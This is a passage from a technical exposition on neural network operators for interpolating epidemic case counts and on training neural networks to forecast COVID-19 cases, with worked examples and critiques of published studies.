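The function $\eta$ is a sigmoid that equals 0 up to $-m$, never decreases, and equals 1 from $m$ onwards. In all their experiments it is the ramp, which climbs in a straight line from 0 at $-\tfrac12$ to 1 at $\tfrac12$, so $m=\tfrac12$. Subtracting one shifted ramp from the other gives a triangular hat:

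$$\varphi(u)=\max(0,\,1-|u|).$$

Each hat peaks at its own node and reaches zero at the two neighbouring nodes. Between $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$, therefore, only two terms of the sum are left. If $p=(t-t_i)/\delta$ is the fraction of the step already covered, then

$$S_n(X,t)=(1-p)\,X_{t_i}+p\,X_{t_{i+1}}.$$

With the ramp activation, the operator gives a straight line between neighbouring counts, the same line that a spreadsheet draws to join the points of a chart.

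It is still a genuine one-hidden-layer network. Write $U_k$ for the ramp unit that climbs from 0 at $t_{k-1}$ to 1 at $t_k$ (taking $t_{-1}=-\delta$ and $t_{n+1}=T+\delta$). Each hat is $U_k-U_{k+1}$, and collecting terms gives

$$S_n=X_{t_0}U_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}(X_{t_k}-X_{t_{k-1}})\,U_k-X_{t_n}U_{n+1}.$$

Each unit adds one day's change in the count. The final unit subtracts the entire last count, starting as soon as the data end.

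The word "stochastic" in the operator's name refers only to its coefficients. The operator takes one observed series and produces one curve, without probabilities. Saini and Singh distinguish their method from generative models, which produce new random paths.

Other activations in their class change only how the weight passes from one node to the next. *Interpolation for Neural Network Operators Activated by Smooth Ramp Functions* (2024) studies one in which the weight on the next node is $10p^3-15p^4+6p^5$. The resulting curve has no corners, but its slope is zero at every node. A growth rate read from it on a reporting day is therefore always zero, even when cases are rising or falling. The curve also can't reproduce a straight-line rise, which the plain ramp reproduces exactly.

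### Four days, and the day after

Suppose a town reports 120, 180, 150 and 210 cases from Monday to Thursday. The four nodes are one day apart, so $n=3$ and $\delta=1$. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, the two active hats both have height 0.5, and the operator gives $0.5\times180+0.5\times150=165$. The table compares this operator with two related ones. Costarelli's 2014 version divides by the sum of the hats. The other replaces each hat with a bell made from the logistic function, $\tfrac12[\sigma(u+1)-\sigma(u-1)]$ with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and divides by the sum of the bells.

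| Time | Reported | Ramp operator $S_n$ | Ramp, divided by the sum | Logistic bell, divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 120 | 120 | 120 | 153 |
| Tuesday | 180 | 180 | 180 | 161 |
| Midway to Wednesday | – | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Wednesday | 150 | 150 | 150 | 169 |
| Thursday | 210 | 210 | 210 | 177 |
| Midway to Friday | – | 105 | 210 | 180 |
| Friday | – | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 183 |
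| Saturday | – | 0 | undefined (0/0) | 187 |

The ramp operator falls to half of Thursday's count within half a day and to zero by Friday, where it stays because all the hats have ended. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which apply only between the first and last nodes, but it means the operator cannot be used to forecast. Extending the last segment would give 270 for Friday, and repeating the last count would give 210. Both rules are reasonable, but the forecaster has to add them, and they would work equally well without the operator.

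Between the nodes, the hats already add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing. Beyond the last node, the division keeps the curve at Thursday's count for just under one day. After that, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The tails of the logistic bell never reach zero, so its formula returns a number for next week. Far beyond the last day of data, the weight on each day is about 2.7 times the weight on the day before, and the output settles at 190. With a long series, the last count would get 63% of the weight, the one before it 23%, and earlier counts progressively less. This is exponential smoothing, a long-established forecasting method, but here the smoothing rate comes from the shape of the logistic function rather than from the town's case counts.

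The divided operators also can't forecast a new peak. Their weights are never negative and add up to 1, so their output always lies between the smallest and largest values they receive. *Kantorovich–Kernel Neural Operators* (He, 2026) connects such networks with the classical theory of positive operators and shows that deep stacks of them have a diffusion limit. Diffusion, the process by which heat spreads along a bar, lowers peaks and fills troughs, so adding layers of this kind smooths the curve further without extending it.

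### The error bound and its proof

For random processes, Saini and Singh use a mean-square version of the modulus of continuity:

$$W(X,h)=\max\big\{\mathbb{E}|X_t-X_s|^2:\ |t-s|\le h\big\}.$$

This is the largest expected squared change over any stretch of length $h$ or less. Their main theorem is that, at every time $t$ between 0 and $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,|S_n(X,t)-X_t|^2\le W(X,\delta).$$

The proof is short. Between two nodes, the two active weights add up to 1, so the error is a weighted average of two differences:

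$$S_n(X,t)-X_t=(1-p)(X_{t_i}-X_t)+p\,(X_{t_{i+1}}-X_t).$$

The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. Both nodes lie within $\delta$ of $t$, so each expected square is at most $W(X,\delta)$, and so is their average.

If the process also satisfies $\mathbb{E}|X_t-X_s|^2\le C|t-s|^{\alpha}$ for some constant $C$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the bound becomes $C(T/n)^{\alpha}$, which is the rate $n^{-\alpha}$ in the paper. Anastassiou's bound has the same form, but he chooses $\alpha$ in the proof, whereas here $\alpha$ measures how rough the process is. For Brownian motion, the standard model of a path that moves at random at every instant, $\alpha=1$, so doubling the number of nodes halves the bound.

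The theorem is correct, and all it uses from neural network theory is a pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1. It bounds the expected error at each time separately, but the worst error anywhere along a path can be much larger.

### Checking the simulation

Saini and Singh test the operator on an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random path that is constantly pulled back towards its average. It runs from time 0 to 10, with a pull of 0.5 and noise of strength 1. Over short stretches the pull hardly matters, and the path behaves like Brownian motion. This makes it possible to predict their results with no network at all. When a Brownian path is fixed at two nodes a distance $\delta$ apart, its squared distance from the straight line between them is on average

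$$p(1-p)\,\delta,$$

which is largest at the midpoint, where it is $\delta/4$. Averaged over the whole step it is $\delta/6$.

With ten steps, $\delta=1$, so the average squared error of straight-line interpolation should be about 0.167, or 0.164 after allowing for the pull. The paper reports 0.187, 0.181 and 0.165 for three simulated paths. The theorem's bound for this process holds, but at about 0.79 it is more than four times the largest of these errors.

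The paper also follows the error at a single time, 3.70, as the number of steps grows from 5 to 100. It describes a "monotonic decrease", but the errors it reports go up and down. This happens because, by the formula above, the error depends on both the spacing of the nodes and where 3.70 falls between the two nearest ones.

| Steps $n$ | Position of 3.70 between its nodes | Expected squared error | Reported, average of three paths |
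|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% of the way | 0.210 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.120 | 0.129 |
| 35 | 95% | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 45 | 65% | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 60% | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| 95 | 15% | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 100 | on a node | 0 | 0.000 |

Going from 35 to 45 steps made the reported error about 17 times larger. It is 0.091 at 45 steps and 0.044 at 80, although the paper states that the error is below 0.01 from 30 steps onwards and nearly negligible beyond 65. At 100 steps the nodes are 0.1 apart and 3.70 is one of them, so the operator returns the value it was given, and the reported error of about $5\times10^{-30}$ is computer rounding.

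Three paths are too few for the individual figures to mean much, but together the figures match straight-line interpolation of a Brownian path, which is what the operator does.

### An almost-sure proof that works only at the nodes

Saini and Singh state a theorem that, for any process with finite mean square, $S_n(X,t)$ converges to $X_t$ almost surely (with probability 1). A result about a single path would suit epidemics better than an average over many paths, because a country has only one.

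Their proof considers the event $A_n$ that the error at time $t$ is at least $1/n$. It uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma, by which, if the probabilities of $A_1,A_2,\dots$ have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of these events happen. For the finite sum the proof relies on the preceding theorem, which covers only the nodes. At a node the error is exactly zero, so the probabilities are zero too. Between nodes the available bound is Chebyshev's inequality,

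$$\mathbb{P}(A_n)\le n^2\,W(X,\delta)\le C\,T^{\alpha}\,n^{2-\alpha},$$

and this grows with $n$.

The theorem is false as stated. Let $T=1$, and let $X_t$ be 0 at every time except $t=1/\sqrt2$, where it is 1. The nodes are fractions $k/n$, so none of them equals the irrational number $1/\sqrt2$. The operator therefore gives 0 at that time for every $n$, while the true value is 1.

The conclusion does hold for a process with continuous paths, by a simpler argument. A continuous path on a closed interval changes very little over a short enough step, so the line between two nodes stays close to it. But the error can exceed $1/n$, the bound given in the proof. In the simulation with 95 steps, the typical error at time 3.70 was $\sqrt{0.0081} = 0.09$, more than eight times $1/95$.

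### From processes to case counts

The theorems describe what happens as the spacing between nodes shrinks to zero. Daily case counts have no values between days, so the spacing can't usefully go below a day. India's series for 2020, which Saini and Singh use, has at most 366 daily counts. With a node on every day, the operator returns each count unchanged and the measured error is zero.

The bound also depends on $W$, an expected value over all the courses the epidemic might have taken. For a single observed series, a forecaster can use the ordinary modulus of continuity, which is the largest change seen over one step. In early October 2020, the spreadsheet backlog raised the UK's published count from 12,872 to 22,961 in a day, so the error bound at a spacing of one day is at least 10,089 cases.

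Reporting noise is a deeper problem, because the theorem guarantees convergence only if $W(X,h)$ goes to zero as $h$ does. Suppose each day's count includes an independent reporting error with variance $v$. The expected squared difference between any two days' counts is then at least $2v$, however slowly the epidemic is moving. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 100 cases, the bound never gets below about 141 cases. The operator also reproduces the noisy count exactly at the nodes. The paper treats this as accuracy, but a forecaster needs to estimate the underlying case curve without the reporting errors.

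For India, Saini and Singh use 100 steps for the whole year and write that the curve captures the oscillations "while filtering out high-frequency noise". With 100 steps, the nodes are about 3.65 days apart. The operator takes the value at each node and ignores the counts in between, so it leaves out most of the data without averaging any of it. (The nodes mostly fall between dates, and the paper does not explain which count it uses there.)

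The redrawn curve looks smoother mainly because it has fewer corners. If daily errors are independent with variance $v$, its noise has variance $v$ at the nodes and $v/2$ midway between them, with an average of two thirds of $v$. A seven-day average would reduce the variance to $v/7$.

The redrawn curve reproduces the weekly reporting cycle less accurately. Recording a seven-day cycle properly requires more than two samples every seven days, so the nodes must be less than 3.5 days apart. With nodes 3.65 days apart, a regular weekly wave appears as a false one with a period of about 7.6 days, and its swings grow and fade about every 85 days. A reader could easily mistake this for a change in the epidemic or in reporting.

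The English backlog shows how much the operator's curve depends on where the nodes fall. With nodes on 30 September and 4 October, the operator gives 15,035 cases for Friday 2 October. The published UK figure for that day was 6,968, and the corrected figure was 11,754. With nodes on 2 and 6 October, the operator skips both inflated days and the backlog disappears, but neither curve has filtered the data.

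Saini and Singh also report errors for the last 14 days of the year in four countries. These errors belong in the discussion of held-out data.

### Averaging over intervals

Kantorovich-type operators, named after the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, do average. They replace the value at each node with the mean over a short interval:

$$K_n(f,x)=\frac{\sum_k\left[n\int_{k/n}^{(k+1)/n}f(u)\,du\right]\phi(nx-k)}{\sum_k\phi(nx-k)},$$

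where $\phi$ is a bell such as the logistic one above. *Approximation by the Extended Neural Network Operators of Kantorovich Type* (2023) gives the practical reason: recorded times are often slightly off, and one usually knows more about a signal around a point than exactly at it. Costarelli and Piconi add that the average acts as a smoothing filter.

This suits case counts much better. If the interval is one week, the term in brackets is the weekly total divided by seven. However, the formula assigns the mean over an interval to the start of that interval. If cases double every week, the mean over the coming week is 44% above the level at its start, so the curve runs ahead of the epidemic. Moving each mean to the middle of its week removes most of the bias, but the curve still uses later counts, a drawback it shares with any centred average.

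Researchers now study the end of the series as a separate problem. In *Approximation and Shape Preserving Properties of Neural Network Operators*, Costarelli and Vinti (2026) prove results on how operators behave at the endpoints, including the ramp as a special case. The method in the 2023 paper extends the curve past each endpoint, holding it at its endpoint value, before averaging. This clearly improves the fit near the ends in the paper's example, the function $x^2$ between −1 and 1. For a case series, extending the curve past the latest date means adding the familiar baseline forecast, which repeats the latest count, by hand.

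Averaging does not always improve accuracy on noisy data. *Comparative Approximation Analysis of Generalized Neural Network Operators on Damped Time Series* (Karateke, 2026) compared the two approaches on 60 months of a simulated, slowly fading oscillation with random noise, using the first 48 months to choose the settings and the last 12 as a blind test. The operator with point values had a mean absolute error of 0.779, and the Kantorovich version 0.814, probably because averaging added slightly more error by flattening the oscillation than it removed by reducing the noise. A third version, which replaces the integral with a weighted sum of a few values, did about as well as the Kantorovich one with less computation.

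The point-value operator explained 95% of the variation in the test year. That would be remarkable for a forecast, because these operators omit the division and their bells fall towards zero soon after the last value. Most likely, the operators were given values from the test months and the test measured how well they reproduced them. If so, it is a fair test of the smoothing settings but not of forecasting.

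### Random neurons and a known kernel

Saini and Singh have also built a version that puts the randomness into the neurons. Saini and Singh (2026), in *Kantorovich-Type Stochastic Neural Network Operators*, consider processes of the form

$$X_t=\int\zeta(t,s)\,dW_s,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion and the kernel $\zeta(t,s)$ is a fixed function that determines how strongly a random shock at time $s$ affects the process at time $t$. The operator averages the kernel over small squares and uses the averages as coefficients. Each neuron is itself a random quantity, computed from the same Brownian path. The mean-square error shrinks at a rate that depends on how smooth the kernel is and how fast the activation's tails die away.

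Using it requires knowing $\zeta$ and the path of $W$, and nobody knows either for an epidemic. Estimating the kernel would be the whole forecasting problem. The process must also have mean zero, and case counts don't, so one would first have to subtract the expected epidemic curve.

The simulation uses $\zeta(t,s)=t^2s$, which makes $X_t$ equal to $t^2$ times a single random number. One observation after time zero determines the whole path, so there is very little randomness to approximate. With $n=20$, the operator gives 0.112 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.103. At the end of the interval, the part of the curve a forecaster cares about most, it gives 0.343 and the true value is 0.412, an error of 17%.

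The printed formula also mistakenly uses only squares on the diagonal, where $t$ and $s$ cover the same interval. The convergence theorem behind it requires squares covering every combination of $t$ and $s$. For example, with the kernel $\zeta(t,s)=t-s$, the average over every diagonal square is zero, so the operator is zero for every $n$ even though the process is not. Summing over the full grid fixes this.

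The earlier *Fractional type multivariate neural network operators* (Kadak, 2023) replaces the ordinary integral with a Riemann–Liouville fractional integral of order $\alpha$ (a third meaning for this letter), which weights values within an interval by a power of their distance from its end. At $\alpha=1$ all the weights are equal, which gives the plain Kantorovich average, and a smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight close to the end. Kadak proves convergence, with rates in terms of the modulus of continuity, and applies the operators to the trend of COVID-19 to demonstrate their "modeling capabilities". The adjustable order allows a closer fit to a known curve but adds no information about the weeks after the curve ends.

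### Where the formulas help

Operators are useful for preparing data, and the plain ramp version is often enough. Unlike a polynomial through the same points, it never produces a negative count from non-negative ones or creates a peak between two nodes.

The obvious use of interpolation is to fill gaps in reporting, which works if it is applied to the cumulative total. If a region with 100 cases a day skips Tuesday and reports both days' cases on Wednesday, its total might go from 1,000 on Monday to 1,200 on Wednesday. A straight line between them gives 1,100 for Tuesday, and subtracting gives 100 new cases on each day. Interpolating the daily counts instead gives 150 for Tuesday and 200 for Wednesday, or 350 cases where there were 200. Interpolating the total can also turn weekly totals into daily figures that add up to them, or estimate the seven-day total ending on any weekday. A trained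 neural operator needs its input curves at fixed times, and the interpolation can supply those values.

The Kantorovich versions are worth trying for a smoother result. Costarelli and Piconi used one to rescale satellite images and found that it outperformed bilinear and bicubic interpolation, especially on a measure of how well the image's structure is preserved. Bilinear interpolation is the two-dimensional form of the ramp operator, so in that task averaging the data worked better than interpolating between individual points.

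The error bounds help in choosing the node spacing. If cases in a smooth wave at most double in a week, straight lines between weekly nodes lie no more than about 6% above the curve while cases are growing. That may be accurate enough for a chart, and daily values would add little. The bound depends on a known limit to how fast the curve can change, so it applies to the epidemic curve only after the reporting noise has been removed.

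Filling a gap requires the next count after it, so a gap that is still open on the forecast date has to stay open.

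## Training a network to predict the coming weeks

A neural network trained to predict later counts from earlier ones can forecast without a separate rule for what happens after the last observation. A neural network operator needs such a rule because its weights come from a formula that approximates the observed curve. Whether the trained network's forecast is more accurate than repeating the last count depends on the training set-up and on how closely the coming weeks resemble the past.

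### One window, step by step

Suppose a town reports 200, 260, 330, 400, 460, 500, 480 and 430 cases in eight successive weeks. The first step is to cut the series into examples. Each example pairs a window of consecutive counts, which is the input, with a target, which is the later count that the network should predict. With three-week windows and targets one week ahead, the eight counts yield five examples.

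| Window | Target | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 260, 330 | 400 | Training |
| 260, 330, 400 | 460 | Training |
| 330, 400, 460 | 500 | Training |
| 400, 460, 500 | 480 | Validation (when to stop) |
| 460, 500, 480 | 430 | Test |

The examples stay in time order. *Comparison of ARIMA, ES, GRNN and ARIMA–GRNN hybrid models*, a study of India and the United States, instead tuned its network on days drawn at random from March 2020 to May 2021. A random day usually has neighbouring days on both sides in the training data, so testing on it measures interpolation rather than forecasting.

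The second step is scaling, because activation functions such as tanh barely respond to differences between very large inputs. A common method subtracts the smallest training count and divides by the range, so that the training data run from 0 to 1. A new wave can then exceed 1, which is outside the range the network was trained on. Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *A self-driven ESN-DSS approach*, left room for growth by dividing by a further factor of 20, but they concede that the right factor is hard to choose near a turning point. Taking the maximum from the whole series, including the test weeks, would keep later waves within the range, but it would leak information about their height into training.

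Growth rates avoid the ceiling. For the third window, the inputs become $g_1=\ln(400/330)=0.192$ and $g_2=\ln(460/400)=0.140$, and the target becomes $\ln(500/460)=0.083$. An output of zero now means "the same as last week", which is the baseline forecast. (Weeks with zero cases need separate treatment.)

For example, a network with one hidden unit might compute $\hat g=v\tanh(0.5g_1+g_2)$, with $v$ currently 0.6. The hidden unit gives $\tanh(0.236)=0.232$ and the output is 0.139, so the forecast is $460\,e^{0.139}=529$ cases, while the town reported 500.

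The third step is to choose a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. This example uses the squared error, which is $(0.139-0.083)^2=0.0031$. Its slope with respect to $v$ is $2\times0.0556\times0.232=0.0258$, and gradient descent moves $v$ slightly against that slope. With a learning rate of 1, $v$ falls to 0.574 and the forecast for this window drops to 525. Training adjusts every weight this way over many full passes through the training examples, each called an epoch.

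When one network covers many places, squared error on raw counts gives too much weight to places with large counts. An error of 1,000 cases in one city weighs as much as an error of 10 cases in each of 10,000 villages. Absolute error reduces this imbalance. Quantile losses, which produce prediction intervals, are covered in the discussion of uncertainty.

The fourth step is early stopping. After each epoch, the forecaster computes the loss on the validation weeks, stops training when this loss no longer improves, and restores the weights from the best epoch. The training loss does not show when to stop, because it often keeps falling while forecasts get worse, especially with a short history.

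Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can give different forecasts. The usual remedy is to train several networks and take the mean or median of their forecasts.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

The network above predicts one week ahead. A recursive forecast reaches further by treating each prediction as if it were an observation:

$$\hat y_{T+1}=f(y_T,y_{T-1},y_{T-2}),\qquad \hat y_{T+2}=f(\hat y_{T+1},y_T,y_{T-1}).$$

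A direct forecast uses a separate network, or a separate output of one network, for each horizon: $\hat y_{T+h}=f_h(y_T,y_{T-1},y_{T-2})$.

Recursive forecasting, which feeds each prediction back in as input for the next, needs only one model, but its errors accumulate. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases a day and true growth of 3% a day. After two weeks it would have about 1,510 cases a day. A model that estimates growth at 5% would predict about 1,980, and one that estimates it at 1% would predict about 1,150.

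| Days ahead | True count | Model with 5% growth | Model with 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 1,050 (+2%) | 1,010 (−2%) |
| 7 | 1,230 | 1,407 (+14%) | 1,072 (−13%) |
| 14 | 1,513 | 1,980 (+31%) | 1,149 (−24%) |

An error too small to notice on the first day grows to 31% after two weeks and would reach 71% after four. The overestimate grows faster than the underestimate, so the average of the two forecasts is 1,565, which is still too high.

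A direct 14-day model can have the same error, but it learns from what happened 14 days after similar windows. If growth usually slowed within two weeks, its forecasts will reflect that. Direct models have fewer training examples at longer horizons. The town's eight counts provide five examples for a one-week horizon and only two for a four-week horizon. Using separate models for each horizon can also give jagged forecasts, such as a high week between two low ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) combine forecasts of hospital admissions across horizons to balance accuracy against consistency.

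### What the main architectures compute

An autoregressive feed-forward network is the ordinary one-hidden-layer network $N(\mathbf{x})$ plus a constant. It takes the last $p$ counts as input and predicts the next one. With $k$ hidden units it has $k(p+2)+1$ adjustable numbers, so 15 daily counts and 8 hidden units require 137. Using it means assuming that the last $p$ counts contain everything relevant and that the same pattern leads to the same outcome in any month. *Epicasting* (Panja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant that uses wavelets, which are short wave-like filters, to separate the slow and fast movements of a series, and then fits a separate network to each part. Its 15 test series covered influenza, malaria, dengue and hepatitis B.

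A recurrent network reads the window one step at a time and carries a summary forward. The most popular kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. At each step it combines the new input $x_t$ with its previous output $h_{t-1}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_f[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_f), & i_t&=\sigma(W_i[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_i),\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_o[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_o), & \tilde C_t&=\tanh(W_C[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_C),\\
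C_t&=f_t\odot C_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde C_t, & h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(C_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory $C_{t-1}$ to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde C_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much to pass on. If the old memory is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.2 and the candidate −0.5, the new memory is $0.9\times0.8+0.2\times(-0.5)=0.62$. If the forget gate is 0.9 at every step, about 35% of a memory remains after ten steps.

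In the usual training set-up, an LSTM's long memory starts empty for every window, so an LSTM with a ten-week window has no information about last winter beyond what its weights retain from training. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler version of the LSTM with two gates. The echo state network that Wang, Li and Wang used leaves its recurrent weights at random values and fits only the output weights, by linear regression, which makes training very fast.

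Temporal convolution slides one small set of weights along the series and applies an activation function $\varphi$ to each result:

$$z_t=\varphi\Big(b+\sum_{m=0}^{K-1}w_m\,y_{t-md}\Big).$$

Seven weights of 1/7 on consecutive days give the weekly average, and a weight of 1 on today and −1 on the same day last week gives the weekly change. The network learns other useful filters during training. Increasing the spacing $d$ lets it cover more days with the same number of weights. Four layers with two weights each and spacings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 days cover 16 days. Convolution assumes that a local shape, such as three days of faster growth, means the same thing whenever it occurs. This is doubtful when a reporting backlog and a new variant can produce the same shape.

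Attention, the basis of transformers, compares the current situation with each earlier one. It turns the comparison scores $s_i$ into weights and averages the information $v_i$ attached to each earlier time:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad z=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i.$$

Suppose three past weeks have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and cases then changed by +20%, +5% and −10%. The scores convert to weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which give a weighted average change of +13.6%. Real transformers apply the same kind of weighting to learned features rather than directly to outcomes. Attention works well if the series contains similar earlier periods, which a first wave lacks. The basic calculation also ignores the order of the weeks, so the network needs each week's position as an extra input.

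Spatial networks pass information between regions. Niu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Neural Network for Fitting and Forecasting COVID-19*, give every region a list of hidden numbers. If $s_t$ holds these lists and the matrices $W_i$ describe distances, shared borders or travel between regions, then

$$s_{t+1}=b\Big(s_t+\sum_i W_i s_t\Big),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=a(s_{t+1}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small feed-forward networks. A surge in one province thus changes the next state of the provinces linked to it. The method assumes that the links stay fixed, although lockdowns cut travel sharply. A later version keeps the matrices' contributions separate and adds recent counts as an input. From the third step onwards it has to use its own predictions there.

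### Results against strong and weak comparators

In *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021) compared COVID-LSTM, a model for US counties, with unusually strong competitors. They trained it on weekly data from April 2020 and tested it over the 17 weeks from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021, which covered the rise, peak and decline of the winter wave. Its forecast is the median of the forecasts from ten networks, each with two LSTM layers and a ten-week window. The table gives the mean absolute error in cases per county per week.

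| Forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last week | 91 | 140 | 180 | 215 |
| US hub's combined forecast | 79 | 122 | 155 | 183 |
| COVID-LSTM | 87 | 111 | 121 | 133 |

One week ahead, the network was only 4% better than repeating the last count, and worse than the hub's combined forecast. Four weeks ahead, its error was 27% lower than the hub's. This is impressive, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the hub's teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while Lucas and colleagues built their model afterwards, probably with data that included later corrections. A single winter wave is also a narrow test for a model meant to work in any season.

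Two other comparisons in the paper are much weaker than they look. One competing model had an error of 811 cases a week, nine times that of COVID-LSTM, but it covered only 199 counties, probably large ones. Over the 50 most populous counties, the two models had similar percentage errors, at 24% and 22%. The error also depends on the choice of target, since scoring the same COVID-LSTM forecasts against smoothed counts cut the one-week error from 87 to 63.

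Niu and colleagues did not include the last-value baseline. They predicted active cases (confirmed cases minus recoveries and deaths) in China, Italy and the United States. For the United States, they trained on 300 days of 2020 and forecast the next 30. Four of their models show that a model can fit the data closely and still forecast poorly. The errors are root mean squared errors, in active cases.

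| Model | Error on training data | Error on the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 10,500 | 270,800 |
| Plain feed-forward network | 14,800 | 423,600 |
| Best spatial network | 48,400 | 199,300 |
| Sum of bell curves | 122,200 | 163,500 |

Of the four, the bell curves predicted future cases best, although they fitted past cases worst. For Italy, over 15 days, the best spatial network had an error of 19,200, compared with 25,900 for the plain network. Around China's February peak, the plain network did better, with an error of 850 compared with 5,400 for the best spatial network. Niu and colleagues used the best of ten runs for the plain network, which may understate its typical error. Their spatial model also did better for January 2020, but splitting one month of data 90/10 left only about three days to predict.

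Hybrids combine a network with a classical method. In *Stochastic forecasting of COVID-19 daily new cases across countries*, Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and Rai (2022) first apply the Theta method, which in effect takes a smoothed current level and adds a constant change for each day ahead. An autoregressive network then predicts Theta's errors, and the final forecast is the sum of the two. They held out the last 60 days of data, ending on 26 February 2021, to test the hybrid on the United States, Brazil, India, the UK and Canada. In three of the five countries, it beat the other methods, including exponential smoothing and ARIMA (a standard linear model of a series' own past values and errors). None of the hybrids handled the change of pattern in the US series well.

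It is unclear how much the network contributes to forecasts this far ahead. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that the influence of past errors decays exponentially, so by day 60 the forecast probably depends mostly on Theta's straight line. Their largest network has 352 weights, about one for each day of training data. They describe taking logarithms of Theta's errors to keep the forecasts positive, but many of those errors must be negative and so have no logarithm.

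Other early comparisons had conflicting results. Daniyal, Tawiah and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparison of Conventional Modeling Techniques with the Neural Network Autoregressive Model (NNAR)* that an autoregressive network outperformed conventional models in Pakistan. *A hybrid of artificial neural network, exponential smoothing, and ARIMA models* recommends a single exponential smoothing or ARIMA model over a complicated hybrid. In the study with randomly drawn days, the hybrid came closer to the US series, while plain ARIMA came closer to the Indian one.

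Alizadeh, Samaei and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting with a Hybrid Deep Learning Method Using CNN-LSTM*, combine convolution with an LSTM and choose the settings with a search inspired by the hunting behaviour of whales and grey wolves. They use daily data for 24 countries from March 2020 to December 2022 and test on the last 20%, so the test period starts in about mid-May 2022. According to the abstract, the method improves on ARIMA, but the results compare only neural networks. The improvement over the next-best method, a convolutional GRU, was not statistically significant. The average ranks used in that test cannot be right either, because one of them is 12.17 and only six methods were ranked.

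The errors look tiny because they are on a 0-to-1 scale. If the reported loss is a squared error, a loss of 0.0001 means a typical error of 1% of the series' range. For a country whose daily cases once peaked at 100,000, that is 1,000 cases a day, which is a small error at the peak but makes the forecast useless in a month with 500 cases a day. Repeating the last count might have scored just as well, but the paper does not include that baseline or state how many days ahead the forecasts reach.

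The hyperparameter search covers two filter counts, six filter widths, three pooling sizes and four LSTM sizes. This gives 144 combinations, few enough to try them all. Alizadeh and colleagues say the convolution captures spatial patterns, but they fit each country separately, so the network has no information about neighbouring countries.

The 2025 hospital study by Wang and colleagues used a much better comparator, the US hub's combined forecast. During the Omicron surge, their spatial LSTM had a lower error than the hub forecast at every horizon, by 27 admissions per state at 7 days and 69 at 28 days. By then, hospital reporting was mandatory and more consistent than case reporting, so the result may not apply to case forecasts.

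### Extra inputs, and when they arrive

An extra input, such as mobility or weather, is useful if it changes before cases do and is available on the forecast date. A recursive model that takes mobility as an input needs next week's mobility to predict the week after, whereas a direct model needs only the values known today. A test that uses the recorded weather or mobility of the target week gives the model information that no forecaster would have had.

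COVID-LSTM used two daily measures from Facebook, the change in people's movement since February 2020 and the share who stayed close to home. It also used an index of cases in socially connected counties. *The geographic spread of COVID-19 correlates with the structure of social networks* (2020) introduced this index, social proximity to cases. For county $i$ in week $t$ it is

$$P_{i,t}=\sum_j \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_h S_{ih}}\,r_{j,t},$$

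where $r_{j,t}$ is the number of cases per 10,000 people in county $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the probability that a Facebook user in one county is friends with a user in the other. If a county has 75% of its connections with a county at 40 cases per 10,000 and 25% with one at 8, its index is 32. The friendship data change only once a year, so the index is available as soon as the other counties report, and it inherits their reporting delays. Wang and colleagues removed the equivalent index for hospital admissions from their model and found that it had indeed improved the forecasts. Lucas and colleagues did not run that check for cases. They did find that adding income, age, voting and other fixed county characteristics gave no improvement.

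Data on symptom searches are available quickly, but news coverage can raise searches as much as illness does. Test counts are usually published with case counts and help distinguish more infection from more testing, although they miss home tests. Wastewater measurements don't depend on who seeks a test, which is useful now that few people do. However, samples take days to collect and analyse, and rain or a change of laboratory can alter the readings. All these signals may be revised later, so a fair evaluation also needs the versions that were available when each forecast was made. Speed also matters because the US hub allowed one day between the release of data and the deadline for hospital forecasts.

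Adding inputs does not reliably improve forecasts. Komodromos and colleagues removed groups of inputs from XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and measured the average error over the next seven days in Cyprus. Without weather data, the error rose from 24.9% to 33.7% in one test period, but by less than one percentage point in the other two. With only two years of data, weather may have served only to identify when particular waves occurred. Removing vaccination data lowered the error in all three periods. When they added hospital, policy and weather data to a version of ARIMA, an older model, that already had detailed case data, the error fell in one period and rose in two. The ARIMA model had a lower seven-day error than XGBoost in every period.

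### Copying, flattening and running away

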